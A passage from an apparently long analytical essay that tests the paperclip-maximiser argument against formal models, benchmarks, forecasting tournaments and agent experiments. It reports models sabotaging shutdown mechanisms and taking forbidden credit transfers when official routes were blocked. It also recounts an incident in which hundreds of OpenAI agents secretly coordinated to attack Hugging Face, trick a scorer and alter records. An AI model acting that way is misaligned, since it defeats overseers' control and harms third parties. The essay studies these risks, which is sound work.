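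| "Human", "harm" and similar concepts are not basic parts of the model. | No, any such meaning would be a label. | No, people are a label on one region. | No, the rules define the boats and the points. |
| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything. | No | Yes | No |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction. | Only if we label one that way | Only if we treat lost bits as deaths | No, a crash could at most kill the captain. |
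| The agent may have a way round restrictions. | No | No | Partly, through loopholes its designers missed |
| Experts could find nearly optimal strategies and prove it. | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Kovarik and colleagues judge that Coast Runners fails the extinction condition, and that its circling boat meets the condition about unknown possibilities only to a limited degree.

The two models that experts can solve fail most of the other conditions. A perfect simulation of the real world would meet every condition except the last, because nobody could work out the best strategy in it. Kovarik and colleagues think this difficulty is general, because each condition seems to make a model more complicated, and a model that met all of them might be impossible to solve. The alternative, experimenting with more and more powerful AI, could cause the disaster it was meant to investigate. So they raise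 the possibility that, if AI does threaten extinction, current scientific methods cannot detect the threat.

They also suggest dividing the question into smaller problems and studying each with a manageable model. The Bit Universe may be useful in this way because it shows how an agent's concern for one region affects what it takes from there, though we can't use it to determine whether people would die. We also don't always need to find the best strategy. Looking for a limit, as the Los Alamos physicists did when they studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, may be easier than solving a complete model.

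### Questions to put to a model

Anyone who relies on a formal model should be able to say who chose the distribution over goals, and why. Turner and colleagues give every rearrangement equal weight, and Gallow gives every possible world an independent value. Both choices are convenient when we know nothing, but we know something about AI systems because people train them for particular purposes. Suppose developers succeed in adding the bonus of 0.5 to A with probability q, and all four values otherwise have the same distribution. Staying on is then best in a proportion 0.75 − 0.48q of cases. This proportion falls below one half if developers succeed slightly more than half the time, and it is still about 27% if they always succeed. Judging whether a particular system would resist therefore requires evidence about q and the size of the bonus.

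Readers can also ask what the modeller left out, and whether putting it back would strengthen or weaken the conclusion. Robustness analysis applies this kind of test to any scenario. The small case leaves out what the agent would lose by resisting shutdown, and including it makes staying on less attractive. The case also leaves out what happens in the world after shutdown. A paperclip maximiser might welcome being switched off if it expected its replacement to make more paperclips, but it would have a strong reason to stay on if it expected the factory to close.

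A reader can also check whether the opposite conclusion would have been as easy to derive. In the Bit Universe, suppose the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 2. The agent gains 1 for every bit it burns in the human region to restore one in the other, so it strips the human region. If the human region has a weight of 3 instead, the agent strips the other region and sends the energy to people. Thorstad points out that the designers presumably set these weights, and that they could easily give people a high one in the model. The same theorem supports either conclusion, depending on a weight that is left unexplained in the model. The Los Alamos result was harder to reverse, because the physicists had already exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure.

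## Comparing the scenario with how existing AI systems behave

We can't prove with a theorem whether a real AI system would resist being switched off, but researchers can put one in that position and watch what it does. No existing system is much like the machine in Bostrom's story, so watching today's systems is informative only if one of the premises gives us reason to expect behaviour from them that we wouldn't otherwise expect. P1 and P3 are the most promising premises for this kind of test.

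### From a premise to a prediction

P3 gives us a prediction about present systems only if we assume that they too choose actions because those actions help with their task. Suppose an agent has a job to finish and could take another team's computing budget without permission. If it takes the budget because the budget is useful, it should do so more often when the budget would help than when it wouldn't, and more often still when there is no honest way to finish. If it takes the budget because it misread its instructions, usefulness should make much less difference.

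P1 leads to a different prediction. A system that maximises one quantity should push towards the same result every time, so any behaviour its developers didn't want should follow a pattern.

If the prediction fails, that might mean that P3 is false, or only that the added assumption is false and present systems don't choose their actions this way. Testers should decide beforehand which of the two they would give up.

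Anyone comparing the scenario with an existing system should also write down their prediction before seeing the result. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would accept being switched off, and it answers yes. A believer in the paperclip argument can say the model is hiding its aims, and a sceptic can say it has none. If it answers no, the believer can say this confirms the argument, and the sceptic can say the model is imitating science fiction. Because each of them can explain either answer afterwards, neither learns anything from the test.

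Omohundro made his prediction about the chess robot early, in 2008, but he gave no way to measure whether a robot was "sufficiently powerful" or its designers careful enough. AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that, on the classic arguments, we would expect systems that reason better to have a stronger tendency to maximise, but language models had become excellent reasoners without seeming to maximise anything. That prediction is a reasonable one to draw from the arguments, but its failure is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because AI Frontiers drew it when the models' behaviour was already known.

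### How far one result should move a belief

The following numbers are only for illustration. Someone thinks there is a 20% chance that P3 is true of a certain kind of system. Before running a test, they decide that an agent of this kind would take the forbidden budget with probability 60% if P3 is true and 30% if it is false. The rule for revising their belief is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if the premise is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

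A 20% chance that P3 is true is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The agent is twice as likely to take the budget if P3 is true as if it is false, so if it takes the budget, the odds become 2 to 4, which is a chance of 33%. The probability that the agent leaves the budget alone is 40% if P3 is true and 70% if it is false, so if it leaves the budget alone, the chance that P3 is true falls to 12.5%.

Before the test, the chance of seeing the agent take the budget is 36%. Weighting 33% by that chance and 12.5% by the remaining 64% gives an average of 20%. This average always equals the probability held before the test, so anyone who would become more confident after one result must become less confident after the other.

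A second test that also favours P3 by two to one would raise the chance from 33% to 50%, but only if it is independent of the first. If both tests use the same badly worded instructions, the wording may skew both results in the same way.

People can easily forget to ask how likely a result would be if the premise were false. In early experiments, models working on simple maths tasks often sabotaged the mechanism that was about to shut them down. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. If models confused by the instructions would have done the same thing, the result is about equally likely whether or not the premise is true, and it should hardly change anyone's mind.

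### Errors with a pattern and errors without one

The most direct test of the prediction from P1 comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A system that always answers 12 has a bias of 2, or 4 when squared, and a variance of 0. A system that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Both systems have the same total error, but only the first errs in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

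They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

In all these settings, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, when Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

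The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent and perhaps slightly less so, though that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger, which means their systematic errors shrank faster than their inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues take the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

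Critics object that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. Suppose an old model has a total error of 0.2, half of it variance, and a new one has a total error of 0.01, 90% of it variance. The new model counts as far more incoherent, although its squared bias has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001 and its variance from 0.1 to 0.009. A large share of variance isn't reassuring either, because one well-planned theft may matter more than 999 muddled failures.

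The tasks may also have little to do with pursuing goals. Wrong answers to chemistry questions usually result from missing knowledge of chemistry. An agent can also vary its actions while pursuing the same goal, as a goalkeeper does when he dives left or right unpredictably to stop penalties. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target, so it is hard to apply to open-ended goals.

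Difficulty is another possible explanation. Models reason for longer on harder questions, and they probably guess more on them too. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but still less consistent, so question difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. But a model may reason for unusually long because it is already stuck, in which case the long reasoning does not cause the inconsistency. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, most models' errors became slightly more consistent, which supports this interpretation.

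The study is good evidence that models from mid-2025 became unreliable in long tasks. It is weak evidence against P1, because models would make muddled mistakes on science questions whether or not some later system maximises a single quantity. It is also more relevant to Yudkowsky's version of the story than to Bostrom's, because Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had sound training targets, and they expect consistent errors to dominate in capable systems if the target itself is wrong.

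### What models write when somebody asks

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, bears more directly on P3. It introduces InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, an AI organising a climate conference learns that influential sceptics may disrupt the event, and has to describe its plans, including steps that people "may not immediately notice". Another AI model then judges whether the answer shows the behaviour being tested.

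In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow a single model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers have released copies saved at many stages. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct results, mostly in mathematics and programming. If rewarding results produces instrumental goals, the rate should rise during this stage.

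| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental | Agreement between two AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After learning from preferences, just before reinforcement learning | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning, the peak | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Most of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% happened before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the number of instrumental answers first rose from 29 to a peak of 35 out of 76, a change small enough to be chance, and then fell to nine by the end. Alparslan and colleagues give slightly different significance figures in their abstract and in the body of the paper, but all of them support a real fall from the first stage to the last. In a larger model from the same family, the share of instrumental answers also fell, from 35.5%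 to 22.4%.

The judges are a weak point. On average the two agreed on about 69% of answers. They agreed on 55% at the peak, but two judges who each flagged half the answers at random would agree on 50%. They agreed on 88% at the end, but two judges who each flagged a random 12% of answers would agree on about 79%. *SysAdmin* (2026), a separate test of power-seeking in AI agents, reports that its AI judges tended to be too strict and flagged merely excessive actions as power-seeking, so its researchers had to revise the judges' instructions. The direction of the OLMo-3 results is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

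A written answer can show that a model can produce this kind of reasoning, and how readily it does so for a particular prompt. That refutes the claim that models never do it. But it can't show that the model would act on the reasoning or has a goal that lasts beyond the conversation, since a writer can describe motives they don't have or hide ones they do. The fall to 11.8% might mean that training weakened the tendency, or only that the model became less likely to express it. Alparslan and colleagues think that finding out which is true would require studying the model's internal workings.

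Changing the wording of the prompt is a partial check. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same 76 scenarios to measure how far a short addition to the prompt raises or lowers the rate. The more a sentence or two can change the rate, the less we can infer from it about any settled goal.

The OLMo-3 results are evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always makes a model more instrumental. They are weaker evidence against P3, because a model rewarded in training only for solving a maths problem gains nothing from extra resources or from staying switched on.

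### What models do when a shortcut would help

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested actions, and their experiment closely matches the prediction about the forbidden budget. They gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when its team is short of credits. It can cut costs and request more credits, or move credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that will shut down the agent's machine or a training run. A program checks what the agent changed, so the main results don't depend on a judge's reading of its words.

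The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The comparisons between versions of the tasks are more informative than this total:

| Version of the tasks | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 of 210 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 of 210 |

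Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to how often they took the shortcut. Making the shortcut useful or necessary made a large difference, as we should expect if models take it because it helps with the task. In 74 of the 83 clearest cases, the model had tried the official route first.

This supports the assumption that some present systems choose actions because they are useful. It gives less support to P3, which also requires the gains from such actions to outweigh the drawbacks. When the official route was open, the models took the forbidden shortcut less than 2% of the time.

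Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When GPT-5.5 found the official route to more credits blocked, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 suggest that developers can counteract Omohundro's drives, at least in short tasks with little at stake. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of risk in real use. They also found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users' interests.

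### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Researchers choose the temptations in laboratory tests, but the one that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 was unplanned. The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three investigators wrote after six days at OpenAI's offices.

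The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that this was the most common reason in the agents' reasoning, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

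The motive fits the prediction from P3 fairly well. In May, two months earlier, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had reported finding that blocking the official route increased forbidden shortcuts the most. An impossible task blocks the official route completely. The agents then sought access and information that nobody had given them, because these would help them pass.

The other half of P3, resisting interruption, matched the agents' behaviour less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to get information for the group, contrary to the prediction that each agent would protect itself. A defender of P3 can reply that these agents had little to lose, since the agents recruiting volunteers often approached those that had nearly used up their budgets. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the event, so it shouldn't count as a success for P3.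 A fair test would be to predict, before another such incident, that agents with a good chance of passing will volunteer much less often than those without one.

The incident is weak evidence for P1 because passing a test is a limited goal. But it casts doubt on the idea that AI failures in long tasks will mostly be muddles, since hundreds of agents worked for days towards a shared aim. However, Hägele and colleagues studied single models from a year earlier, and they warned that cheating to earn a reward would remain a problem.

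A single incident can't show how often AI agents would do such a thing. People investigated this one because it was so serious, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same test. METR's investigation also had unusual limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, though METR states that the removals didn't matter to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so AI agents did much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its investigators.

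METR's remit also excluded the questions that matter most to a forecaster: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and how their training led to the incident.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, expresses more alarm in her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) than the joint report does. She compares the attack with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far the behaviour has come, not the probability of a takeover. Her reasons are the scale of the attack, the cooperation, the ambition and the efforts to alter records. These are good reasons to expect trouble from stronger agents, but they do not settle whether P4 is true.

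### When good behaviour proves little

Proponents of the paperclip argument have a reply to the objection that most AI systems behave well. A weak system that resists its developers will probably fail, so it would lose more than it gained by resisting. Under P3, it therefore has no reason to resist, and a system that understood its position would cooperate until it was strong enough to win. Good behaviour from a weak system thus doesn't show that it would behave well once it was strong.

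Critics reply that this protects the scenario from any useful test. They say proponents treat a system's misbehaviour as a warning, but explain good behaviour by saying the system is too weak or too cunning to misbehave openly. Evidence could then count against the scenario only after a system had become strong enough to destroy us, which would be too late.

Both sides are partly right, as the rule for updating shows. Suppose, again for illustration, that a weak system would misbehave in a certain test with probability 10% if the premise is true and 1% if it is false. Starting from 20%, misbehaviour would raise the chance that the premise is true to 71%, while good behaviour would lower it only to about 18.5%. So proponents can consistently treat one bad result as strong evidence and one good result as very weak evidence. But they can't dismiss good results entirely, because ten independent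 ones would lower the chance to about 9%.

Someone who says good behaviour is no evidence about the premise must also say that misbehaviour was equally likely whether or not the premise is true. So they can't cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence for the premise.

To make the claim testable, its proponents need to replace "sufficiently powerful" with something measurable. They could predict, for example, that resistance to shutdown will become common once agents can complete software projects that take skilled people a month. If agents pass that point and still accept shutdown, the proponents should lose confidence in the claim by an amount they stated beforehand.

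Researchers can also test whether agents behave well only because they would lose to their overseer, without waiting for stronger systems. In a closed test environment, they could use a modest program as the overseer, so that the agent really could defeat it. If the explanation is right, agents should behave worse as the overseer gets weaker. If they still behave well when any agent could beat the overseer, that is evidence against the explanation.

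An agent that recognises the test could spoil this experiment. In 11 of their 1,680 runs, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the model suspected a test, and in ten of those it didn't take the shortcut. They could not detect suspicions that the model didn't write down. Good results should therefore count for less when a model is good at telling tests from real work, which researchers can measure separately.

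Sceptics who think that learning from human text makes AI systems safe should also say in advance what behaviour would change their minds. If they would have named hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack, they should be less confident now than they were in June 2026.

Proponents can still fall back on the claim that no system will show any sign of resistance, in any test, until it can defeat humanity. This claim is coherent and might be true, but the behaviour of present systems, good or bad, is not evidence for or against it. Proponents would have to support it entirely with their arguments for the premises.

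## Asking experts and forecasters

Tests on present systems can't settle whether a far more capable one could overcome human opposition, as P4 requires, so anyone who wants an estimate now has to rely on judgement. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist, points out that people who debate AI policy already do this. They assume that the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly ever state the estimate they start from. Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting people with relevant knowledge to state their estimates, usually as probabilities.

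### The steps of an elicitation

1. Choose people whose knowledge bears on the question, include some who disagree, and publish how you chose them.
2. Define the event so precisely that two strangers would later agree on whether it had happened.
3. Ask each person separately for a probability and the reasons behind it.
4. Let them read and discuss one another's reasons.
5. Ask again, still separately.
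6. Combine the answers, and report how widely they were spread.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because the first speaker in a meeting can pull everyone else's estimates towards her own. If a famous professor opens with 10% and nine colleagues then say "about 10%", their answers may add no information to hers.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, participants answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again, usually for several rounds. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The narrower range wasn't necessarily more accurate, since people may move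 towards the middle just because others are there.

Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that she is 90% sure contains the answer, with a 5% chance of missing at each end. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. On 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should miss about twice. An expert who misses four times, twice at each end, scores about 0.62. One who misses ten times, five at each end, scores about 0.00014 and gets almost no weight. Both figures assume that the other answers fall evenly above and below the expert's medians. The method multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do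 well by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

Questions used to test experts' judgement should resemble the question they will be asked to assess. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, but there are no records of superintelligent machines trying to take over. The nearest substitutes are questions about AI over the next few years, and people who answer those well may be no better than others at judging what will happen by 2100.

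How the analyst combines the answers can matter as much as the discussion. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 5% and 20%, the median is 0.2% and the mean is about 5%.

### A tournament about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest exercise of this kind on AI extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The rest were superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. The political scientist Philip Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers first identified superforecasters in a four-year contest sponsored by an American intelligence agency. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they put the top 2% of their volunteers in teams, which beat professional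 intelligence analysts.

Participants in the 2022 tournament first made their forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then discussed their forecasts, first with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts and later in groups that mixed the two. Nobody could be rewarded in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

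The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group's estimates changed much over four months of discussion.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding also fits a simpler explanation, that these participants sincerely expect danger only from much more capable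 systems, but this doesn't explain why they misjudged other people's forecasts.

The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about other dangers, including nuclear weapons and disease, though the gap was widest for AI. The gap may partly reflect who becomes an expert, since people who choose to study a danger were probably already more worried about it than most.

Scott Alexander offers another explanation in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). Many participants may never have encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, may not have given even clever people enough time to absorb them.

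### What the first results can settle

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI:

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
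| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores together, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a general habit of expecting technology to move fast.

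Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would predict that AI won't kill everyone, and it would seem accurate until such a catastrophe happened.

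The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide which long-term estimate to trust. Waiting until 2100 won't help much either. If humanity gets there without an AI extinction, someone who said 0.38% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and someone who said 3% will have given it 97%. By the rule for updating, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Better evidence would have to come from events before 2100 about which the two groups disagree more sharply.

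### Looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the institute looked for such events through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. The results appeared in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) and in the journal *Risk Analysis* as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (2025).

Eleven of the study's 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the group medians don't represent what experts in general believe.

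Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, both groups could state the other side's case well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, rather than anything a sceptic had said.

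This result counts against Alexander's explanation, since these people had time to understand the arguments and still disagreed. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers in other collaborations said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main issue. Participants and organisers proposed about 250. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and later asked for about an hour's work on each of four. They scored each question by how much a person should expect to learn from it. Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. The calculation is equivalent to:

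VOI = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

VOI stands for value of information, and D measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if AI did this by then and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Using base-10 logarithms, the VOI of this question for her is about 0.0045. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the value of a perfect answer. That would have made it one of the better cruxes for the concerned group.

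These are some of the questions, with each group's median answers. Figures in one row may come from different people.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned; sceptics) | Concerned: risk if yes; if no | Sceptics: risk if yes; if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off | 25%; 1% | 25%; 22.8% | 1%; 0.1% |
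| Three of five named safety researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32.4% | 0.1%; 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30%; 5% | 28%; 16.7% | 1%; 0.02% |
| At least four peer-reviewed studies show models in different fields developing convergent intermediate goals | 65%; 14% | 21%; 21% | 0.15%; 0.10% |

For both groups, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters did, and the concerned group if safety researchers did. This may be reasonable, since if someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen new evidence. But then both groups could see the same event and each wait for its own authorities to interpret it.

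The question about METR's findings did the most to reduce the disagreement between the groups. In the middle pair, Yael, who was concerned, put the risk at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%. If the answer was yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If the answer was no, which both thought more likely, Yael's would fall to 19.4%. On the study's measure, learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

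A crux could change the sceptics' minds a lot, but they had to regard this as unlikely because their estimates of the risk were so low. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of kinds of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The concerned group placed nearly all of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the following centuries,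 partly because they expected robots to lag behind software and a "long tail" of tasks to keep needing people. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

So in the paperclip argument they would disagree more about when P4 becomes true than about whether it ever does. They also disagreed about P2 and P5, since the sceptics doubted that AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill everyone, and thought that doing so would be hard even for an advanced AI. The agreement about the next thousand years deserves less weight than the agreement about 2100, because nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

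### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can change people's answers more than months of discussion. In an experiment reported in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. People have little feeling for the difference between 1% and 0.001%, so a percentage scale may push them towards numbers they use in daily life, while a list of rare accidents may push them towards much smaller ones. The experiment doesn't establish which format gives the better answer, but it shows that many people have no settled estimate before they are asked.

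Experts' forecasts can also depend on how a question is worded. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and the median answer was 5%. When the question covered only disasters of this kind caused by people failing to control AI, the median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict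 themselves, but the two medians can't both be right.

The institute had a different problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts it surveys repeatedly. In a 2025 survey, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each description matched best. It first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure she will win the election. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

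Critics also complained that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Anyone who expected less than this still had to choose it. One of the institute's researchers replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, which allows for slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both replies are fair, but the second suggests that respondents read the descriptions very differently, which would make their answers hard to compare.

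Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive depend heavily on how forecasters define it. Suppose one expert uses the term only for a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every desk job, and another uses it for a system that can do most office work passably. They could give dates decades apart even if they agree on what AI systems will be able to do and when.

The word "catastrophe" is also ambiguous. The adversarial collaboration counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out or if, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars. A world in which machines ruled eight billion people would not count, though it would be permanent disempowerment under P5. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected for this reason, and thought extremely bad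 outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

### Turning the premises into questions

The probability of the whole paperclip scenario depends on machine learning, computer security and farming, and few people know much about all three. It is therefore better to ask different experts about each premise separately. To tell knowledge from guesswork, we can ask whether a specialist would do better than an intelligent newcomer, and whether anyone has checked specialists' answers to similar questions.

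The table gives possible questions. The dates and thresholds are only examples.

| Premise | A question with a definite answer | Who has relevant knowledge | What is left to guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | By the end of 2030, will an independent test find an AI agent that pursues the same quantity in ten unrelated tasks, and carries on after its user says there is enough? | Researchers who train and test agents | Whether it would keep doing so as its abilities grew |
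| P2 | If so, will the agent go on increasing that quantity in a simulation where doing so kills people? | The same researchers | Whether it would behave the same way outside a simulation |
| P3 | By the end of 2028, will leading agents break a rule to gain resources in more than 20% of test runs where the permitted route is closed and breaking the rule carries a stated penalty? | People who run such tests | Whether they would fight for resources that people were defending |
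| P4 | By the end of 2030, will METR or a similar group conclude that a model can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the laboratory? | Evaluators and computer security specialists | Whether any system could defeat governments acting together |
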